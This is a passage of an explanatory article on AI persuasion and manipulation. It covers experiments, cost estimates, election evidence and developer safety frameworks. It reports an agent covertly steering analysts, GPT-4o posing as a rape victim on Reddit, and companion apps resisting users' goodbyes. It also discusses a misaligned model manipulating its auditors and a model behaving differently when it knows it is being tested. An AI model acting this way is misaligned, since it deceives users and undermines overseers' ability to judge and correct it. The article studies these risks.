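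During the task, participants had to make four decisions on which competent analysts could disagree. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and a hidden system prompt instructed it to make the best honest case for that option. The agent could not distort the data and had to change its view if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned preference, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that none of them guessed.

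| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield relative to operating costs | 92% |
| Weighting | Count each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels after statistical adjustment, or compare changes over time | 82% |
| Farms covered | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

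These rates, which Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* lists, average 86 per cent. If the agent had had no influence, the figure would have been 50 per cent, because a coin flip picked its side. Following the agent 86 per cent of the time means choosing a given option in 86 per cent of cases when the agent favours it and in 14 per cent when it does not, so the effect of the agent's preference is

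86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

If no analyst chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin toss determined about 72 per cent of these decisions, and the other 28 per cent would have been the same either way.

#### Persuaded or merely agreeing

When two options are both defensible, accepting a colleague's suggestion is reasonable and saves time. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* therefore objects that following a sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. Some of the 86 per cent probably reflects indifference. In 39 per cent of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side, perhaps often before the participant had any view.

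Among people who already had a view, 60 per cent switched sides when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed. Indifference does not explain this difference, which is also too large to put down to chance. But it probably rests on few decisions, since participants can have spoken first in no more than about 46 of the 200 (fifty people making four each).

KIberblick compares the agent's role to anchoring, in which the first figure or proposal pulls later judgements towards it, as with the estate agents and their listing prices. But the agent also gave reasons, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. This is the same one-sidedness as in the book descriptions, even though the model was instructed to be honest.

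#### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme, 54 per cent of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured ending it. In the main analysis the difference was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, the probability of a result at least that strong if the agent had no effect. TecnoAndroid notes that the test was one-tailed, meaning it could detect an effect in only one direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of roughly 0.14.

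Participants had less freedom at this stage because the task set a threshold of a 3 to 4 per cent gain in productivity, and they now had an estimate to compare with it. But the agent had already helped to produce that estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the earlier decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 61 per cent of the time. With 50 people, the difference is only about ten recommendations, so the analysis needs repeating on a new sample. If the result holds, an agent could steer a conclusion by steering the choices that lead to it, without ever arguing for the conclusion itself.

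Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave the agent stronger preferences than it might normally show, so the 86 per cent figure is limited evidence about everyday use. The study also had only one task, with invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience of such analysis. The team registered its plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent without assigned preferences still favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91 per cent of runs. Research teams using that agent might reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

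The agent may also have helped the analysts who used it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that another 11 analysts chose to work without AI and took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those with the agent. Six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 had less experience on average, so the comparison cannot show that the agent prevented errors.

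### Asking people whether they were influenced

When the analysts explained their choices after the task, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent anywhere. Some news reports, including those by Obozrevatel and Mediafax, misreported the 15 per cent as the share who admitted taking their arguments from the AI. Not mentioning the agent is weak evidence that an analyst was unaware of its influence, because someone explaining why she measured yield per hectare would normally give the reason and not the name of whoever suggested it.

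Their answers about ownership are better evidence. Of the group, 52 per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Those who always took the agent's side were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. He wants analysts to make the agent state each choice and why a competent person might choose differently.

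TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Chiara Marcoccia, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, in which 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say they did not know. Those who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI were far less likely to say they did not know. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

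People do sometimes notice when they are being influenced, however. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on investment decisions, divided 240 participants by self-reported investing experience. The less experienced group moved further towards the AI's advice and also felt more influenced by it. The analysis was exploratory and compared groups, so it does not show whether individual investors could tell how far the advice had moved them. The more experienced investors moved less but rated the AI higher on moral trust, which might be expected to go with following its advice.

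## Evidence from outside the laboratory

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot, but a political campaign or a foreign government cannot count on people doing so. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still, so AI will have less influence than laboratory results suggest.

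Tadepalli finds no visible effects of AI persuasion in elections or on social media. He argues that such effects should be visible if the experiments were a good guide, because every campaign and intelligence agency can now use models that out-argue champion debaters. His claim covers only direct communication of information and opinions, not other kinds of influence, such as an AI that controls what a platform recommends.

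Simon mostly describes the experiments accurately, but he likens the written messages in the levers study, which were less persuasive than chatbots, to social media posts and television advertisements. Those messages were 200 words of plain text. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* and found the advertisements just as persuasive.

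### The cost of reaching people

In the first of two experiments, a chatbot argued to some participants that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees that a state charges its own residents, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Support rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups and was still about 5 points higher a month later. In the second experiment, advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds matched the chatbot across three issues and did slightly better on one measure.

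These results probably understate what a chatbot can do now. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their instructions emphasised rapport and listening. They typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a whole conversation, while the AI that beat the debaters wrote about 300 in a single message.

Chen and colleagues then estimated what each method would cost a campaign:

cost per persuaded voter = (cost of reaching one person + cost of running the chatbot) / share of people persuaded

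For the share persuaded, they used the 5 points that remained after a month. Running the chatbot cost about 5 cents per conversation. To measure the cost of reaching people, they spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people did. Each conversation therefore cost $3.63 to obtain and $3.68 in all, which gives

3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74.

When they also offered people a dollar to take part, the figure was $53. On Prolific it was $48. (Simon, citing the later journal version, gives the range as $48 to $75.)

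The traditional method in this comparison was a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. Campaign practitioners put its price in the 2024 election season at $50 per thousand views, or 5 cents each. But people who see an advertisement before a video pay less attention than people in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the measured effect would survive. The median answer was 14 per cent and the lowest was 1 per cent. They used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 points to 0.05 and gave

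0.05 / 0.0005 = $100.

They applied no such reduction to the chatbot, although they acknowledge that this may overstate its effect. The ranking depends on that choice, as a recalculation from their figures shows:

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Chatbot, per persuaded voter | Advertisement, per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot 100%, advertisement 1% (as published) | $48–74 | $100 |
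| Chatbot 100%, advertisement 14% | $48–74 | $7 |
| Both 14% | $341–526 | $7 |
| Both 1% | $4,780–7,360 | $100 |

Treating chatbots and advertisements somewhat differently is fair, because a person typing replies must be paying attention, while someone shown an advertisement may be looking away. But if the median expert's estimate for advertisements was right, a chatbot would have to persuade between a third and a half of the people it talked to to match advertisements on cost.

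Even on the published assumptions, the chatbot loses its cost advantage over the advertisement if the price of the Meta advertisements used to reach people rises by only about 36 per cent. A conversation would then cost $5, and at a 5-point effect the two methods would cost the same per persuaded voter. If the price of the Meta advertisements doubled, the chatbot would cost about $146 per persuaded voter. Campaigns might well pay more than the researchers did, since advertising prices rise before elections and people respond more readily to a university than to other sponsors. At the prices the researchers paid, a chatbot with a lasting effect of 10 points instead of 5 would cost $37 per persuaded voter.

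A campaign would also run out of willing people. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered payment, and 73 of them (under 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million people, about half the adult population, would persuade 57,000 voters. "Persuaded" here means that a person now supports a policy, so the number of changed votes would probably be smaller.

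### The 2026 midterm elections

Tadepalli's main evidence comes from the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and he says Republicans did about 90 per cent of that spending and then lost badly. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount, but says Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the advertisements, not of the spending. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), published on 4 September, had counted at least 164 such advertisements, with Republicans responsible for most of the advertisements and most of the spending.

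Tadepalli also compares the election results with the polls. If AI advertising had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This test is weak for two reasons. An AI-generated advertisement cannot answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is little evidence about how well conversation persuades. An election also has no control group, and Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. Even if the advertisements worked as well as Chen and colleagues assume, $187 million at $100 per persuaded voter would have persuaded 1.9 million people, or about 1.4 per cent of 130 million. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of that size.

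Campaign text messages written by chatbots more closely resemble the experiments. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns give a language model approved material and let it hold thousands of conversations a day, some meant to change minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, adopted the method despite being, in his words, "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the texting business expect AI to transform campaigning, while others call political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI will not improve.

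Tadepalli reports that in one campaign only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Of every 100,000 voters, that is 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long exchanges. These numbers fit Simon's point about attention, but they do not make the method a failure. If every reply led to a conversation with a 5-point effect, texting would cost less than $100 per persuaded voter as long as each text cost less than

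0.017 × 0.05 × $100 = 8.5 cents.

If only the long exchanges persuaded anyone, the limit would be about 0.9 to 1.7 cents. A campaign deciding whether to use a chatbot would therefore need to know both how many people reply and how much a brief text exchange changes their opinions.

### Influence operations and the Reddit experiment

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt, often by a state, to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations run from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and that many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes further cases from developers'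 transparency reports. In one, accounts linked to China used AI to write polarising posts for both sides of the political spectrum. Others used it to analyse online discussion or to produce and distribute spam and scams.

These reports are good evidence that text does not attract readers just because it is easy to generate. They are much weaker evidence about undetected operations. A developer can see what an account asks its model to write, but the readers are on other companies' platforms, and an operation that runs an openly available model on its own computers never appears in a developer's records. The operations in OpenAI's first report also used much older models than those that beat the debaters.

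Tadepalli adds a case from social media, where the Midas Project found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell its chips to China. He doubts the accounts changed anyone's mind, but his only evidence is his own impression of such posts.

In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich avoided the problem of attention by running a study on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to change it. The researchers had GPT-4o reply through anonymous accounts without telling anyone. According to Linch, the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users in changing people's minds. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's written arguments alongside posts from the same forum, the model ranked at about the 78th percentile.

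Linch takes this difference as a sign that laboratory tests understate what models can do. But the contractors judged the quality of the arguments, whereas the Zurich figure is based on people who changed their minds. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that judgements of persuasiveness rarely predict actual effects. The forum's users had also invited disagreement, so the result is weak evidence about people who have not.

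The Zurich experiment broke basic rules of research on people. The forum's users had not consented to the study and did not know they were in it. The model also falsely claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Users who thought they were hearing from a rape survivor had a reason to trust the account apart from its argument. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

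The lies also make the result hard to interpret, because nobody can tell how much of the model's success came from its arguments and how much from its invented experiences. The 98th percentile therefore does not measure how well GPT-4o argues, and an honest persuader could not expect to match it. Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since people who use AI to cause harm will not follow research ethics either, which is a fair point about malicious use.

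### Chatbots that people already use

Reaching people costs almost nothing if they come to the chatbot themselves. Reuters' *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* quotes an estimate by Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship that about 25 per cent of eligible voters have asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote. A consulting firm's proposal for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, recommended publishing hundreds of policy pages, buying space on websites that chatbots often cite, and adjusting the material until the chatbots' answers matched his platform. The proposal does not show whether the method works or whether Minogue's campaign used it.

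The company that runs a chatbot can influence users more directly by changing the chatbot's instructions. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this over a much longer period than a single paid conversation. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

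| | Change in attitude | Change in support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 percentage points |

Kalla, who also worked on the cost estimates, concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The study is the best evidence for the sceptics because it was preregistered and randomised, and tested the kind of covert steering that many people fear.

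The true effect of the covert chatbot could be zero or somewhat larger than the estimate. If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error would be about ±0.09 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier answers. Even at the top of the resulting range, around 0.12, the covert chatbot would have had a third of the effect of the open conversation.

The result also seems to conflict with the sponsored-books experiment, in which a chatbot with a hidden aim changed many people's choices. The results may differ because the book shoppers wanted help with the decision the chatbot was steering, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot had to wait for someone to mention economic policy. A hidden aim may therefore matter most where people already ask for advice, for instance about what to buy or whom to vote for.

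A small effect could still influence many people if one company applied it to all its users. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. If covert steering moved 1 per cent of them, it would change the views of 1.2 million people worldwide without any spending on advertising. This is a rough upper estimate, since it assumes that Kalla's estimate is exactly right and that every company steers in the same direction.

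#### What ChatGPT told voters

Outside researchers cannot read other people's conversations, but they can ask users to submit questions from their own accounts. CITP Blog's *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), from a Princeton research centre, reports preliminary results from two such audits in five states with competitive Senate races. The first audit had 160 users and took place before the midterms, and the second had 167 and took place about a week after them. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side).

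Users asked, for example, whom to vote for if they cared most about the cost of childcare. Before the election, ChatGPT named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, when users asked whom they should have voted for, it did so in 34 of 616, mostly naming Democrats. Before the election, 78 per cent of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. After the election, it stopped citing that source.

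Memory changed ChatGPT's answers by slightly more than they ordinarily varied from run to run. In the second audit, the difference favoured the user's own party by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). ChatGPT mostly declined to recommend candidates when it mattered, and its behaviour changed within weeks. The audit cannot show whether any answer changed a vote, because the researchers chose the questions and measured the replies rather than their effect on users.

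#### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. A GPT model played the user, opened a casual conversation and later said goodbye. The researchers collected 1,200 replies to these farewells, 200 from each app, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types. In some, the chatbot implied that it would suffer emotionally if the user left. In others, it pressed the user with questions, or ignored the goodbye and carried on.

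Unlike Google DeepMind's researchers, De Freitas and colleagues did not instruct a model to manipulate anyone, so the replies are evidence of how products already on the market behave. Because a machine played the user, the audit does not show how often these replies make a real person stay longer. It also cannot show whether the companies designed the behaviour or the models learned it in training.

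Tadepalli looked for effects in elections and on social media. His search would not find influence meant to keep a person in a conversation she is already having, because that does not show up in polls.

### How much an absence of detected effects can show

Outsiders would find some forms of influence almost impossible to see. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that each conversation with a chatbot is private. Journalists and watchdogs can collect political advertisements and expose false ones, but only the user sees what a chatbot wrote to her, and the companies hold the records. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), the behavioural researcher Rafael Batista explains that the companies also do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources, so outsiders find it hard to know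 what biases shape the answers.

Small effects are hard to find even with good data. Suppose a quarter of voters consult a chatbot and it moves 1 per cent of them in the same direction. The result would be a change of 0.25 per cent in the vote, far smaller than the four-point polling error of 2026. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two groups in an experiment, researchers would need roughly

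n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

people in each group, unless they could use earlier answers to reduce the number.

Influence in opposite directions would cancel out in the totals, so neither party would gain an advantage over its polls. The China-linked operation wrote posts for both sides, which might make people angrier without changing the average opinion. Batista has a similar worry about ordinary use, where a chatbot may select information that reinforces what users already think, leaving them more confident without having learned much.

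This reply also has limits. If chatbots moved a quarter of voters by 10 points in the same direction, as some experiments suggest they could, the vote would shift by 2.5 points. That would decide close races, and people would probably notice if it kept happening. The lack of evidence therefore counts against large political effects in one direction, but it counts little against small or scattered ones, or against effects on purchases and time spent on an app. Anyone who claims that hidden influence is widespread also needs to say what evidence would count against the claim, because otherwise every failure to find such influence can be taken as proof that it is well hidden.

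Kalla's experiment shows that researchers can test the claim directly by randomly assigning people to different chatbots and following them for weeks. Companies could do the same with far more users. They already have the conversations, and by comparing users who happened to receive different versions of a model, they could detect much smaller effects than any outside team can.

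## What AI safety researchers fear from persuasive models, and how developers test for it

The limited evidence from outside the laboratory has not settled the matter for AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm. They worry mostly about systems that are more persuasive than today's chatbots or play a larger part in people's decisions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The consequences would depend on who controls such a system and whom it talks to. Researchers use the term "threat model" for an account of the steps by which harm could occur.

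### Four threat models

#### Influence for whoever has the best persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues describe how AI could concentrate influence among those who already have most of it. A large company, campaign or government with the strongest system could use it to replace professional persuaders in text conversations, not just to assist them, because the system outperforms them. It could then win over more people than its rivals in elections, lobbying and fundraising, even when the rivals have a better case. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

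This threat requires only strong argument, scale and unequal access, and so far access has been fairly open. The models that beat the debaters were commercial products, and even a small, openly available model did well in the levers study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if good persuaders stay cheap, small charities and grassroots campaigners could compete better with well-funded opponents. Those opponents could still pay to reach more people, as they do in advertising.

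#### Companies that decide what their models will argue

Equal access would not remove the influence of the companies that build the models. If both sides in a referendum used the same chatbot, but its developer had trained it to argue for only one of them, that side would have an advantage its opponents could not buy. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power would then flow to the suppliers of persuasive AI rather than its users.

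A supplier could favor one side openly, by publishing a list of positions its models will not defend, or covertly, by having them write weaker arguments for the other side. A campaigner given a mediocre argument could not easily find out that her opponent had received a better one. Neither method requires subliminal techniques to influence voters. Competition limits the danger, since a campaign that one company refuses can go to another, but it would offer less protection if one company's models were far ahead.

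#### Fraud and propaganda without workers

Scams and propaganda campaigns need people to write messages and answer replies, which limits how many targets they can pursue. A language model removes most of the labour cost. At £12 an hour, the rate for ordinary participants in the expert comparison, a 14-minute conversation costs £2.80 in wages. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot costs about 5 cents per conversation to run. A scheme that earned 20p per conversation would lose money with human workers but could profit with a chatbot.

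In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) warn, for example, that terrorist groups could use models to radicalise vulnerable people, and that political actors could use them to target hundreds of thousands of social media users with messages about an election or a conspiracy theory.

Fraud depends on deception, such as a false identity or an invented investment, but the victim can read the whole message. Propaganda can work through ordinary argument, though its operators usually hide who they are. A propagandist must sway many people to change an election, while a fraudster can profit from a handful of victims among thousands who ignore the message. Most known influence operations have failed to find an audience, so their failure is less reassuring about fraud than about propaganda.

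#### Models that persuade the people who oversee them

A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. Developers rely on people to catch such models by testing them and reading their work, and to decide how much freedom to allow them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could use persuasion to influence these people's judgements, including those of its auditors. It might explain away a suspicious result, or make a one-sided case that leads auditors to approve access to more systems when they would otherwise have refused.

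A model trying to persuade its auditors would have to hide its aim, because they would stop trusting it if they knew, but its arguments could be ordinary. In Anthropic's trial, data analysts usually followed an agent without knowing about its assigned preference, though only in choices between defensible options. Auditors have more reason than those analysts to be suspicious, and they can test a model's behaviour without relying on its explanations.

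Persuasive models might even help with oversight. In a method called debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges reached more truthful answers when the debaters were more persuasive. In almost all the experiments on voters and shoppers, by contrast, a single model argued for one side unopposed. Debate can help only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood and the two models do not cooperate.

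### Whether superhuman persuasion is overstated

Sceptics have a good argument from the way chatbots persuade. If the AI's lead comes from supplying many claims quickly, the reader's attention sets a limit on it. In the second experiment on debaters, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the restricted AI about 12, and the difference in persuasive effect was 4.2 points. If persuasion rises by the same amount with each doubling of claims, one doubling adds about

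4.2 / log₂(37 / 12) ≈ 2.6 points.

The AI wrote about 294 words per reply, or some 1,760 words over six replies. At 240 words a minute, that takes about seven minutes to read, half the length of a typical conversation. Doubling the number of claims in the same style would raise the reading time to about 15 minutes for a gain of 2.6 points. Readers would probably lose patience with a faster model before the extra claims made it much more persuasive.

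A second argument, from Simon, is that getting attention is harder than persuading. To support this, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research by Ben Tappin, a member of their team, which found that digital content varies much more in how many people see it than in how strongly it persuades each of them. Platforms also restrict access by checking who their users are, and they may do so more strictly as AI improves. People could learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as machine-made, though labels have not had that effect so far.

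The argument about reading speed applies only to models that become more persuasive by making more claims. The coached debaters matched the restricted AI with far fewer claims, so the choice of claims evidently matters too. A model that chose claims as well as the debaters did and kept its own speed might be considerably more persuasive than today's systems. The argument about attention is strong for mass propaganda but much weaker for companies whose chatbots people already consult. It hardly applies to auditors, whose job is to read what the model writes.

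### How developers treat the risk

#### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of rules for handling severe risks from its most advanced models, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. In the current version (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The company calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

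Each critical level has a lower alert threshold that prompts a closer assessment. If a model reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are good enough, and an internal body must accept it before general release. The company also recommends extra protection against theft of the model, but not the strictest kind, because harm from manipulation builds up slowly and society can defend itself.

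Two features of the framework could weaken it on persuasion. When Google DeepMind judges whether a release is acceptable, it may consider whether competitors already offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. Several companies' models out-argued the champion debaters, so each company could cite the others' models to justify releasing its own. The 2026 version also introduced a lower "tracked" level, with its own safeguards, for significant but less severe risks, but this level covers weapons and misalignment, not manipulation.

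The threshold also leaves out two of the four threat models. Google DeepMind classes manipulation as misuse, which it defines as harm by "threat actors" using its models. This does not cover a company's own choice of what its models will argue. Misaligned models come under a separate level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to avoid basic oversight and to understand the setting it operates in.

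#### The Gemini results

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first published test against the manipulation threshold, a smaller forerunner of the study by Akbulut and colleagues. The test had 610 participants in the United Kingdom, of whom 189 read one-sided cards and 421 talked to a model given manipulative instructions.

On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in their effect on people. It concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the alert threshold.

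Google DeepMind based its decision on the effect on people, because its threshold concerns what someone misusing the model could achieve. A model can therefore behave more manipulatively without moving closer to the threshold. The test was also small, with 421 participants. If they were split equally between the two models, the margin of error on the difference would be about 10 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate improvement. Google DeepMind also does not explain in its report how a given change in answers or petition signatures would translate into severe harm, which makes the conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

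By October 2026, Google DeepMind was devoting about 14 pages to harmful manipulation, including outside testing, in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the report's executive summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons, and stealth and situational awareness, but it does not list harmful manipulation.

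The stealth result matters for the fear that a model will persuade its overseers, because persuasion can help a model only if it hides its aims. thezvi also notes that Argon is much more likely than earlier models to recognise that it is being tested. This complicates every test of manipulation, since a model that behaves differently under observation might show fewer manipulative cues in a study than in use.

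Critics of the framework mostly object that Google DeepMind applies it itself. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes the 2026 changes but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. thezvi thinks the large developers' decisions have seemed reasonable so far, but that none of these developers will commit to anything in advance.

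#### Whether a model agrees to persuade

Kowal and colleagues tested whether models will help someone who wants to cause harm, which a capability threshold does not show. They asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. In August 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion almost every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on clearly harmful ones. By February 2026, newer GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, without any special trick to get round its safeguards.

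Google DeepMind's outside testers had found a low rate of overtly harmful replies when they sent an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy. This is compatible with the less favourable result from Kowal and colleagues, who asked directly for persuasion and counted any attempt. Their test is closer to what a propagandist would do, and the improvement in GPT and Claude suggests that developers can make models refuse such requests within months. Refusals offer no protection with openly available models, because users can train the safeguards away.

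#### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI once had a stricter approach to persuasion than its competitors. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk. The highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, when it began tracking only risks that could cause severe harm. It defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems with persuasion need solutions across society. It would continue to address persuasion through rules against political manipulation and investigations of influence operations.

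OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree that harm from persuasion would probably be slower than harm from a cyberattack, but they drew different conclusions. OpenAI's criteria suit sudden disasters, so persuasion would have difficulty meeting them even if it gradually changed how a country was governed. A threshold is of little use without a way to measure the harm, and Google DeepMind has not yet worked out how to measure it. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance on its chatbot to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. This is a routine product test rather than a new category of severe risk, and it addresses companionship more than political influence.

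Anthropic recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, but left them out of its commitments because it did not think researchers understood them well enough. The company also does research on the subject, including the trial with data analysts. xAI assesses manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks as a capability with both useful and harmful applications, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

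#### The UK AI Security Institute

Much of the evidence on which companies could base a threshold comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a public body. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has evaluated advanced AI systems since November 2023 in areas critical to national security and public safety. Its researchers worked on the levers study, the petition experiments and the comparison with experts. The institute does not set a limit on persuasiveness and cannot stop a release.

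### The EU's second route

The EU AI Act also deals with manipulation through its rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Some of these models pose "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could have large-scale effects on the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025.

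In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts had drafted. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

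The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of enabling someone to strategically distort human behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It gives particular attention to multi-turn conversations and to cases where people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The definition does not require people to be unaware, but it treats cases where they are as more worrying. Akbulut and colleagues read the Code as focusing on outcomes, as the Act does, although the Code also names the means.

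For each of the four risks, a signatory must:

- set out tiers of risk based mainly on what the model can do, and explain which it considers acceptable;
- evaluate the model, normally with help from independent outside evaluators;
- add safeguards if the risk is too high, and hold back the model until the risk is acceptable;
- report its assessment to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
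- keep monitoring the model after release and report serious incidents.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, xAI has signed its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. As a signatory, OpenAI must still assess manipulation in the models it offers in the EU, even though it dropped persuasion from its own framework. The Code's four risks have also begun to appear in companies' own rules. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a copy of one developer's framework that uses them as its main categories.

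The manipulation ban concerns a practice, while the Code concerns a model's capability:

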